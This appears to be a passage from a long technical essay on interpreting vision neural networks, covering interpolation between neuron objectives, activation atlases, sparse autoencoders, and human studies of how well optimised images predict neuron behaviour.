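Even if this explains why different things share a unit, the unit still has no single appearance. An optimised image could show any of those things without showing how they are connected. A row of interpolated images could still start from different facets in different runs.

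Cammarata also made ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but in the improved network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

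These results are strong evidence that a vision network doesn't need messy late layers, but they don't make the original InceptionV1, which produced the published interpolation sequences, any less messy. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although even the neurons that were hardest to interpret seemed to have spread to related features.

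Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata reduced layer 3b from 480 channels to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten channels was interpretable, whereas superposition would predict jumbled ones. A single channel for curves and rings replaced ten earlier curve detectors with different orientations, and two others covered circles. This counts against the idea that a shortage of channels alone causes arbitrary mixtures of features, at least in an early layer with simple features. The result would still matter to anyone choosing a neuron for the end of an interpolation row, because if a channel responds to curves at ten angles, chance determines which angle its image shows.

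Leiphone also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. This is hard to reconcile with Gorton's results, but both could be true, because an autoencoder could find some narrow curve features that no neuron isolates while most of its other features are broad.

### Replies to Cammarata

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, collects several general replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top-tier models. Hilton's figure concerns today's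 largest models, so it has little bearing on unit 55. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, which interpolation is meant to help answer.

The more detailed follow-ups cover only language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in one model had a single role or one that clearly dominated. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and that the count depends on what counts as one concept. Neurons had most of their influence when strongly active, and strong activations were also the easiest to describe. If vision networks are similar, a channel at 10% of its maximum in an intermediate image may contribute something that its own end image doesn't show.

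Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the Gospels, but it added the word "John" in both cases. In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. It could help to study unit 55 the same way, by checking whether later units use its signal in the same way for cats and for cars.

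On the sceptical side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, there could still be too many to follow. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, judges the Goodfire work against the original aim of interpretability, which includes predicting behaviour in situations outside the training data.

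Learned directions also have critics. Potts's *Methodological disaster zone* describes training sparse autoencoders as more art than science and notes that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for finding and controlling concepts in language models. This is a reason to test each learned feature before using it, though it doesn't refute Gorton's findings in InceptionV1.

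### Choosing the two ends

If Cammarata is right, single units are good endpoints for interpolation, preferably in a network with the improved architecture. Their labels need more care than usual. A row that starts from unit 55 would have "V shape" as its first label, whatever animal or vehicle the image shows, and a channel for round objects should be a poor choice for the other endpoint. Lucid's code counts negative values too, so round shapes would keep lowering the score even after unit 55 had become inactive.

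If superposition is common, learned directions are the better choice. In the weighted sum, $d_1 \cdot a$ and $d_2 \cdot a$ replace the two channels' activations, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are columns of $W_d$ scaled to length 1. But learned directions can overlap, and that overlap alone would make the two end images somewhat similar. Optimising the feature strengths in $f$ partly avoids this problem, because the autoencoder can learn to correct for the overlap.

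The tools can also change the result. Gorton found that Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which significantly changed the model's behaviour, and submitted a correction. An autoencoder trained on one version might not work well on the other, and the same unit could produce different images in each.

The evidence favours different choices in different layers. In the early layers of InceptionV1, many individual channels are safe to treat as single features. *Curve Detectors* argues in detail that the curve channels are not polysemantic, though it says some other neurons have no clear meaning. Learned directions are useful in these layers mainly for filling gaps between channels. From layer 4d onwards, a researcher should optimise diverse images for each end and compare them with photographs before making the row. If an end has several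 facets, starting one row from a photograph of each would make the choice of facet visible, although the optimisation may drift away from that facet.

Interpolating only between the neurons that are easiest to interpret would introduce its own bias. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks and found that easily interpretable neurons were no more important to performance than confusing ones. The interpolations could therefore leave out much of what the network relies on.

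## Which mixtures of features occur in real images

Even if the images at both ends of a row are clear, the mixture between them may never occur in photographs. In that case, the intermediate image shows how the network responds to something absent from its training data.

### The number of possible mixtures

Layer 4a has 512 channels, which form 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. Layer 5b has 1,024 channels, which form 523,776 pairs. Someone who looked at one row from layer 4a every ten seconds could see every pair once in about nine 40-hour weeks. Larger combinations are too numerous to inspect this way, because layer 4a has 22 million sets of three channels and 24 trillion sets of six.

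Photographs activate many channels at once. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that interpolation can show how a few directions interact, but that hundreds interact in reality. Its authors write that they have "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

The other channels also make it harder to define when a mixture occurs. Suppose two channels in layer 4a have an activation of 3 at some position in a photograph, and 100 other channels have an activation of 1. Although the two channels are by far the strongest there, the whole activation vector has a length of $\sqrt{9+9+100} \approx 10.9$, and its cosine with the direction for $t = 0.5$ is only 0.39, an angle of 67°. Hardly any photograph will produce an activation vector that lies exactly along a direction with two non-zero coordinates, so it makes more sense to look for positions where both channels are strongly active.

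A researcher could count the positions where both channels exceed some threshold. A million photographs give 196 million positions in layer 4a. If each channel exceeds its threshold at 1% of positions and the two are independent, both will do so at about 19,600 positions. A much higher count would mean that the two features tend to occur together in photographs, and a count near zero would mean that photographs almost never produce the mixture in the network. This method covers only one pair of channels at a time. Other methods use the activations that photographs produce to choose which channels to combine.

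### Groups of channels in one photograph

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues looked for combinations within a single photograph in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They wrote a layer's activations as a table with one row for each position and one column for each channel, then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table with a small number of groups. Each group has a fixed set of channel weights and an amount at each position, none of which can be negative.

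A small invented example has three channels and four positions:

| Position | Ear channel | Fur channel | Grass channel | Amount of group A | Amount of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Group A has the recipe (2, 1, 0) and group B has (0, 0, 3). The ear and fur channels rise and fall together, so they share a group. Their proportions match the interpolation direction with $t = 1/3$, so that mixture is a natural one to visualise. The grass channel is active with them at position 4 but varies separately, so it has its own group. Counting joint activations would not show this difference.

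For layer 4a, the full table has 100,352 numbers. Six groups would need 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248, about 4% as many. The compression loses information, and the researcher has to choose how many groups to allow. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues report that, in their experience, banning negative numbers makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations but more independent and meaningful.

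Each group applies only to the photograph it came from, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* advises against reusing it on others. So a group can show that a mixture occurs at least once, but not that it is common.

### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, extended the search to a million photographs. They made an atlas of a layer of InceptionV1 as follows:

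1. Run a million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record the activations of all the layer's channels at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, a program that arranges high-dimensional data on a plane, to place similar activation vectors near each other.
3. Divide the plane into a grid, and average the original vectors in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average, and display it in its cell.

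The last step uses an objective that differs from the usual one. For an average $v$ and the activations $h$ at one position of the image, the program maximises

$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}},$$

which is the ordinary score $h \cdot v$ multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine makes the remaining channels count. Take the direction for $t = 0.5$, scaled to length 1, and the position described earlier, with two channels at 3 and 100 others at 1. Its ordinary score is 4.24. A position with the two channels at 2 and all others at zero scores 2.83, so the ordinary objective prefers the first. With $n = 1$, the scores become 1.66 and 2.83, and the second wins. Interpolation sequences could use this objective too. Their intermediate images would then have fewer other features mixed in.

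In the atlas of layer 4c, sandy and rocky ground blends into beaches and then into lakes and oceans. Carter and colleagues trace one path through neighbouring cells from water to beach to rocky cliffs, another from one person to a crowd, and a third along which fruits change in size and number. These sequences resemble interpolation rows, but every image comes from an average of activations that photographs produced.

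Carter and colleagues drew the paths on the plane where UMAP had arranged the data, and they point out that a smooth path there may not correspond to any simple path in the original activation space. A beach next to water on the plane is therefore not evidence that the beach lies on the straight line between water and cliffs in that space.

Whether a mixture occurs can depend on the layer as well as on the two features. Sand and water are separate in layer 4c, where both support the class "sandbar", but in layer 5b they seem to have merged into one activation. Each position in a later layer draws on a larger part of the photograph, so it can cover both the sand and the water.

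Averaging can also create mixtures that no photograph contains. If half the vectors in a cell are (3, 0) and the other half are (0, 3), their average is (1.5, 1.5), and the image would show a blend. UMAP makes such mixtures less likely by grouping similar vectors, but doesn't rule them out. A simple check is to compare the length of the average with the lengths of the vectors. In this example, the average has a length of 2.1, while every vector has a length of 3. If the vectors all pointed the same way, their average would also have a length of 3. Carter and colleagues also tried clustering algorithms, whose averages stay closer to real activations, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

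The best evidence that atlases can reveal something about the network is a test on photographs. An atlas comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" contained an image that resembled both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's teeth and mouth. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches for various pairs of classes, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classification changed to the intended class about 40% of the time. They chose the comparisons by hand and tested only one network, so we can't infer from this result how reliable a typical atlas image is.

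An atlas shows which combinations of channels are common, but it can't fully replace interpolation because it hides how much each channel contributes and leaves out new combinations. Interpolation keeps the two neurons separate and isn't limited to combinations found in photographs. A researcher could combine the two methods by checking whether the activations of an intermediate image fall near a well-populated cell of the atlas.

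### Atlases of tissue

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently experts interpret atlas images. They made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, using 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes and a second collection of patches from several kinds of cancer. They chose layer 14 of 24 because earlier layers mainly captured simple patterns and later ones split the data into fragments.

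For each average, their program adjusted an image for 8,192 rounds to minimise $\lVert f(x) - f^*\rVert^2$ rather than maximise a score. Here $f(x)$ is the image's activation vector and $f^*$ is the average. Minimising this distance sets a target for every number in the vector, so the program can't improve the result by driving a few activations far beyond those in photographs.

Four pathologists then labelled the images independently. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

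| Images | Labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| real patches | nine tissue classes | 0.75 |
| atlas images | nine tissue classes | 0.58 |
| images optimised for a class | nine tissue classes | 0.31 |
| atlas images, five cancers | adenocarcinomas grouped together | 0.82 |
| atlas images, eleven cancers | adenocarcinomas grouped together | 0.37 |
| atlas images, eleven cancers | exact type | 0.11 |

The first three rows are the most relevant to interpolation, because they suggest people agree more about images built from measured activations than about images that maximise a class score. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the two kinds of image came from different layers and showed different content. The pathologists could also agree with each other and still be wrong about what the network represents.

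The value for exact cancer types is low partly because some types look alike. Pathologists also disagreed more about real patches from similar-looking types, such as cancers of the colon and rectum. Gustav and colleagues describe the atlases as exploratory summaries of what the model has learned, not as causal explanations of its decisions.

### Summing the neurons behind a prediction

Another way to choose a combination is to take the neurons that contribute most to a particular prediction. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, did this to explain classifications in words. For one photograph, their method works as follows:

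1. Raise the activations in a layer from zero to their values for the photograph in 100 steps, and measure how fast the predicted class's score rises with each neuron along the way.
2. Multiply each neuron's average rate by its activation. The result is its contribution to the score.
3. Select the six neurons with the largest contributions, and optimise an image for the sum of their activations, using MACO.
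4. Use CLIP to find descriptions that fit the image.

One example is a photograph of a cat among cushions. An earlier method that describes the whole photograph gives "cushions" as the explanation, while this method gives "whisker spots".

The objective in step 3 is the equal-weight sum for $t = 0.5$, extended from two neurons to six. The photograph determines which of the trillions of possible sets of six we use, and we know that those neurons contributed to the same prediction.

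Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the network predicts the same class for the optimised image as for the photograph. They used 1,000 photographs and compared neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder.

| Network | Six neurons | Six autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 trained without labels (DINO) | 79% | 48% |
| Vision transformer | 11% | 99% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels (DINO) | 8% | 89% |

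The high figure for ResNet-50 is expected, because the method selects neurons that raise the class score and then activates them. The network was 1.19 times as confident about the optimised images as about the photographs, which suggests that an optimised image can exaggerate what a photograph contains.

The low figures for transformers matter more here, because they show that adding up neurons from one photograph can produce an image that the network responds to quite differently from the photograph. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers entangle features. The signs of the activations may also play a part. A transformer's neuron can have a negative activation, which adds to the class score if the neuron's weight to the class is also negative. For instance, an activation of −2 and a weight of −1 contribute +2. But the objective then raises that activation, which lowers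 the class score. The final features of a ResNet can't be negative, so ResNets don't have this problem. Anyone who interpolates between neurons in a transformer should first check whether photographs activate them in the positive or the negative direction.

Even the successful images match the photographs only partly. For the transformer with an autoencoder, 99% of images kept the photograph's predicted class, but the cosine between the image's class scores and the photograph's was only 0.44, because the scores for the other classes were very different.

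### Straight lines between real activations

None of these methods tests what lies on a straight line between two points in activation space. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues, includes an experiment that does. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, which divides an image into 256 patches and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each. These vectors are called tokens. The experiment has four steps:

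1. Collect the last layer's tokens for photographs from ImageNet.
2. Choose two tokens, $u$ and $v$, and compute points $(1-s)u + sv$ on the straight line between them, with $s$ from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how far each point is from the real tokens.
4. Link every token to its nearest neighbours, find the shortest path from $u$ to $v$ along these links, and measure the distances again.

Points on the straight line soon moved away from the real tokens, while the path through neighbours stayed close to them. The path stayed close partly by construction, because it runs from one real token to the next. The straight-line result is more informative, but it doesn't require any special structure. If two tokens are perpendicular and equally long, their midpoint is at 45° to both, and in a space with 768 dimensions there may well be no other token nearby.

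The experiment still gives reason not to assume that the midpoint between two real activations is also a real activation. A mixture of two tokens can be easy to compute but unlike anything the network produces for a photograph.

### Activations as sums of convex mixtures

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes an explanation called the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which each token is a sum of a few convex mixtures. A convex mixture is a weighted average of reference points, called archetypes, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. One mixture might place the token among animals, close to "rabbit", another among colours, close to "brown", and a third among textures, close to "fluffy". If "rabbit" is (4, 0), "cat" is (0, 4) and "fluffy" is (1, 1), a fluffy animal that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat would be at (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 2).

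The idea comes partly from how transformers work. An attention head, one of several parallel parts of a layer, computes a weighted average of vectors from different patches. Its weights are positive and add to 1, so its output is a convex mixture. The layer then adds the outputs of all its heads. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that this produces sums of the kind they describe, and that linear maps preserve the structure. A transformer also has nonlinear steps between its attention layers, so the proof doesn't show that the final tokens have this structure.

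The hypothesis is consistent with the experiment if different tokens use different groups of archetypes. If all tokens used the same groups, the possible activations would form a single Minkowski sum (the set of all sums of points from several convex sets). That sum is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points can never leave it. With different groups, the whole region is a union of convex pieces, which needn't be convex. For example, suppose the real activations lie on two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is on neither segment, but a path through the corner at (0, 0) stays on the segments.

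More evidence comes from approximating tokens as convex mixtures of archetypes, which must themselves be mixtures of real tokens. With about ten archetypes per image, this was at least as accurate as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features. That is impressive given the tighter constraints, but each set of archetypes only had to fit one image, while the autoencoder used the same features for every image. The archetypes also tended to be active in distinct groups, as the hypothesis predicts.

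Fel, Wang and colleagues call their results "preliminary evidence rather than definitive proof", because other kinds of geometry could produce the same patterns. They also prove that a layer's activations alone generally aren't enough to identify which convex sets were added together. Even a line segment of length 2 could be the sum of two segments of length 1, or of segments of length 0.5 and 1.5. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow the possibilities.

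If the hypothesis is right, the region of real activations has flat sides, and a weighted sum over such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner. An image that maximised the sum within this region would therefore combine pure archetypes, one from each group in use. Changing $t$ would make the result jump from one corner to another, and gradual mixtures such as three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter cat would appear only when several corners tied for the maximum. However, ordinary optimisation does not keep an image's activations inside the region.

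Applying any of this to two-channel images is an inference. *Into the Rabbit Hull* interpolated activations, not objectives, and the experiment produced no images. The midpoint of two tokens may not correspond to any possible input, whereas an intermediate image is an input, and its activations need not lie on the line between those of the two end images. DINOv2 also differs from InceptionV1 in design and training, and its tokens aren't single channels.

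A direct test would measure how far the activations of intermediate images are from those of photographs in the same layer, using the images at the two ends as a baseline because they are optimised too. If the intermediate images are much further from photographs than the end images are, the mixture itself is probably unusual. If all of them are equally far away, optimisation is the more likely cause.

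## Why the intermediate images are hard to interpret

In Lucid's separately optimised row from art patterns to eyes, a viewer might take the ovals at $t = 0.25$ for half-formed eyes and conclude that the network represents something between an art pattern and an eye. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The ovals look like half-formed eyes even to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the row.
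2. The program usually produces such ovals at this $t$, whatever noise it starts from.
3. The network responds to the image much as it responds to photographs of similar things.
4. Photographs with the same content activate both channels.

Strong image priors, frame alignment and polysemantic units at the ends all cause further problems, but these claims can fail even without them.

### Putting an intermediate image into words

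Someone who knows that a row of images ends in eyes can easily label any round shape in the middle as an eye. *VITAL* describes a study with 58 people. In one task, participants saw a class name next to an optimised image and rated how well the two matched. The paper acknowledges that this task is inherently biased, because the name reveals what the image is supposed to show. In another task, participants described an image without any hint, and a program compared their words with the hidden name. For VITAL's images, about 95% of the descriptions had a similarity of roughly 0.5 or more to the name. The corresponding similarity for the other methods was only 0.25.

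The same approach would work for interpolation. One group of people would describe the image for $t = 0.25$ on its own, and another would describe it after seeing the whole row. If 14 of 20 people mentioned eyes after seeing the row and only 3 of 20 did without it, most of those 14 would have mentioned eyes because of the images at the ends of the row.

VITAL's descriptions could be checked against each image's class, but a mixture of two channels has no name to check against. Even a known answer can be hard to recognise in an optimised image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain scans, to optimise images for seven areas of the human visual cortex. One area, PPA, responds to scenes and buildings. Its images consisted of straight parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent declined to interpret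 them as buildings. Without decades of neuroscience, a viewer would probably have concluded that the area detects lines.

The images for another area, MT, had radial and diagonal streaks. MT responds to motion, and Bladon and Bent describe the streaks as frozen motion, like a photograph taken with a long exposure. That is plausible, but someone who didn't know what MT does might have called the streaks sunbeams or grass.

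Everyday words also describe gradual change poorly. If a swirl turned into an eye over 50 images, there might be no single image in which the eye first appeared. A viewer who has to name each image must still switch words somewhere, which can make a smooth change sound like a jump. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, and therefore treats interpretability as something to measure by collecting people's judgements. These judgements can show whether people agree on a word, but people could all agree on a word that doesn't match what the channels respond to.

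Even a good written description of a feature leaves things out. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to predict which of two photographs would activate a sparse autoencoder feature more. Given only a written description, the AI model was right 59% to 74% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model. Given example images instead, it did better in all eight settings, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The same AI model had written the descriptions from images of this kind, so the loss came from putting the images into words.

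A confident description can still be a poor one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe features from six vision transformers in their own words. Participants saw an optimised image, nine photographs that activated the feature, and heatmaps showing where it was active. A program then measured how similar their descriptions of each feature were. The typical similarity ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 across the six models, so people agreed only partly. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5, but agreed least about them. Six models are too few to establish how confidence and agreement are related. Someone looking at an interpolation row usually doesn't have the photographs and heatmaps that these participants had.

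### Different starting noise and exaggerated features

Bladon and Bent ran the optimisation from five different starting points for each brain area. The five images for the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, all had facial features such as eyes, noses and jaws, but in different arrangements. The image with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like.

For this reason, Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by eye instead of taking the one with the highest activation. They did this in their main figure, replacing one of the face images with the clearest face their method had produced. Choosing by eye is reasonable when neuroscientists already know what an area responds to, but for an intermediate image it would introduce a bias, because the clearest image is likely to be the one that best fits what the viewer already expects.

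Publishing every run is safer, and the number of runs determines how much we can conclude. If $n$ independent runs all produce ovals, then with 95% confidence, the share of all possible runs that produce them is at least $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Runs, all with ovals | Lowest plausible share of runs with ovals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |

A single published row shows almost nothing about what usually happens at a given $t$. Repeated runs are especially important with two channels, because the optimization can activate both with a blend, a collage or something that combines parts of each.

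An image that appears in every run can still exaggerate its subject. Bladon and Bent compared their optimised image for the face area with some simpler images:

| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| random noise | −0.020 |
| line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image activated the area about four times as much as the photograph did. It contains facial features, so "face" is a fair description, but it also seems to contain something that no ordinary face has. Bladon and Bent suggest that the optimisation finds patterns outside the range of natural images. Their main images are greyscale. Allowing colour added fine pink and teal texture but raised the activation only slightly, to 0.343.

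This comparison used a single photograph, and all four numbers are a model's predictions, not measurements of a brain. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers optimised images for predicted brain responses, then showed some of them to people in a scanner. The images reliably activated the intended areas. This is some evidence that the general method works, but it doesn't confirm the fourfold difference.

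If channels in a vision network behave similarly, it is misleading to call an intermediate image "halfway". An image that activates a channel half as strongly as the channel's own optimised image would score 0.17 on the table's scale, which is still twice the activation from the photograph. The ovals in Lucid's second image could therefore activate the eye channel as strongly as a photograph of a real eye does, even if they look half-formed to a viewer. The simplest way to find out is to record activations for photographs as well as for the images at the two ends.

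### How the network processes optimised images

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes optimised images the same way as photographs. They used InceptionV1 and the 2017 method of feature visualisation. They chose units in the last layer because each responds to one class, so it is clear what its image should show.

For every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

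- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats ($s_\text{same}$);
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane ($s_\text{diff}$);
- a photograph and an optimised image for the same class ($s_\text{opt}$).

The measure of similarity was a rank correlation, which is high if the same neurons are among the most active in both cases. They then rescaled the results so that pairs from the same class score 1 and pairs from different classes score 0:

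$$r = \frac{s_\text{opt} - s_\text{diff}}{s_\text{same} - s_\text{diff}}$$

In the first two thirds of the layers, $r$ was close to 0, meaning that in these layers an optimised image of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third of the network.

Some difference in the early layers is expected, because optimised images have unnatural colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the similarity should be high by the middle layers, where channels respond to parts of objects. The later rise in similarity doesn't prove that the network reaches its answer in the same way for both kinds of image. The program optimises the image for a unit at the very end of the network, so the similarity has to rise by the last few layers anyway. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat failing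 the check as evidence against a method, but they don't treat passing it as proof that the method is reliable.

They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for class images made with the 2017 method, but they didn't test units in the middle of the network. Layer 4a, which contains Lucid's art and eye channels, is in the part of InceptionV1 where the class images failed. An image optimised for a channel in 4a activates that channel strongly by design, so it might do better there. But the other channels in the layer could still respond to it very differently than they do to photographs.

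An intermediate image has no class, so the check could use photographs that strongly activate both channels instead of photographs of one class. However, $r$ would be unreliable if these photographs resembled each other little more than they resembled other photographs. If $s_\text{same}$ is 0.30 and $s_\text{diff}$ is 0.28, for example, a change of 0.01 in $s_\text{opt}$ moves $r$ by 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it behaves on photographs.

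### What a maximum leaves open

An optimised image shows, at best, where a unit's activation is highest. It doesn't show how the unit responds to anything else. A simple example has two units that each look at an image of only two pixels, $x$ and $y$, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f(x,y) = 0.9x + 0.1y, \qquad g(x,y) = 0.1x + 0.9y$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their optimised images are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. Nobody could predict this difference from the optimised images, even knowing that both units are linear.

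Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. They consider a function $f$ that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1. A viewer knows which images have the lowest and highest activations and what those activations are, and has to predict the activation of any other image. The viewer can always guess the midpoint, $(f_\text{min} + f_\text{max})/2$, which is never wrong by more than half the range.

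The theorem states that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any function, there is another function with the same minimum and maximum, at the same two images, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This remains true even if we know that the function is a neural network, was trained in the usual way, or is made up of linear pieces. A second theorem shows that the viewer isn't even guaranteed to tell correctly whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

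A viewer can make exact predictions only for very simple functions, such as a constant function or a linear function of a single number. If the function is known to change slowly enough, the viewer can at least tell which extreme an activation is closer to.

The theorems concern one function and its two extremes, whereas an interpolation row has several maxima. The extra images add less information than we might hope. Let $S_t$ be the highest possible score for the weighted sum at $t$. For any photograph $p$, the intermediate image then tells us only that

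$$(1-t)\,a_1(p) + t\,a_2(p) \le S_t.$$

On the rounded trade-off curve, $S_{0.5}$ is 0.71. This is an upper limit, so a photograph that activates both channels to 0.7 is consistent with it, and so is one that activates neither. The whole row limits how strongly photographs can activate the two channels, but doesn't show which photographs come close to that limit. Even the limit is uncertain in practice, because the optimisation may stop at a lower peak.

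These results are about guarantees, so optimised images may still be useful for the networks people actually train. The proofs allow arbitrarily irregular functions, and units in real networks may be much more regular. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining it with other evidence such as dataset examples. For Lucid's row, this would mean treating the ovals as a reason to look for shared curve detectors, not as proof that they exist.

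### What people can predict from optimised images

The human experiments mentioned earlier give a better idea of how useful optimised images are in practice. Borowski and colleagues tested one group of 10 people and another of 23. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested 323 people with partly covered photographs.

| Experiment | Reference images | Optimised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski, 10 people | nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
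| Borowski, 23 people | nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski, 23 people | one strongly activating | 65% | 73% |
| Zimmermann, 323 people | nine strongly activating | 68% | 66–67% |

Without reference images, people in the last experiment answered correctly 60% of the time. In the experiment with 10 people, correct answers took an average of 3.7 seconds longer with optimised images than with natural ones.

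The third row of the table is the closest to interpolation, because a viewer usually sees one image for each $t$. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between people who were familiar with such networks and people who weren't. In interviews, some participants said that certain optimised images didn't correspond to any concept they understood.

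Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test by Borowski and colleagues to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Natural images helped more than optimised ones for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

They also made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50. The two photographs had previously been among those that activated the unit most and least, but in the harder version they came from the 99th percentile at each end. Only about 10,000 in a million photographs would activate a unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile, so that is still a strong activation. But with optimised reference images, accuracy fell almost to chance.

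This result is a serious problem for interpreting intermediate images. The optimised images at the ends of a row show what activates each channel most, but they seem to give little information about what activates it slightly less. In the middle of a row, both channels are usually below their maximum. A viewer who recognises part of an eye there is using the end image to interpret activations in a range where people's predictions were poor.

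Colin and colleagues found a flaw that affects many of these experiments. They repeated the task with reference images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. This is probably because the weakly activating images were still shown, so people could rule out the wrong answer without understanding the unit. The same effect may account for part of the accuracy in the earlier experiments.

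To avoid this, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score was between 71 and 86, depending on the model. People evidently learned something about the features from what they saw. But everyone saw optimised images together with photographs and heatmaps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the optimised images contributed.

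In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. The program picks the photograph that resembles the strongly activating images more and the weakly activating ones less. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. They used it to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models, and found that units in more accurate models tended to be harder to interpret.

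None of these experiments tested intermediate images. They all used single units or single features, and Borowski and colleagues left combinations of units for future work. We therefore don't know how well people can make predictions from the images in the middle of an interpolation row. They would probably do no better than with one image of a single channel.

### A test of a reading

A proper test would start with a written description, such as "round shapes with a dark centre activate both the art channel and the eye channel". The researcher would write it down before looking at any photographs, so that the description couldn't change to fit them. The rest of the test could go as follows:

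1. Optimise at least ten images for the chosen $t$, each from different noise and without alignment, and publish all of them.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the ends of the row to describe each image.
3. Record both channels' activations for every image, as shares of their values at the ends of the row.
4. Make the same measurements for a pixel fade and for random pairs of channels.
5. Use the description to predict which unseen photographs activate both channels.

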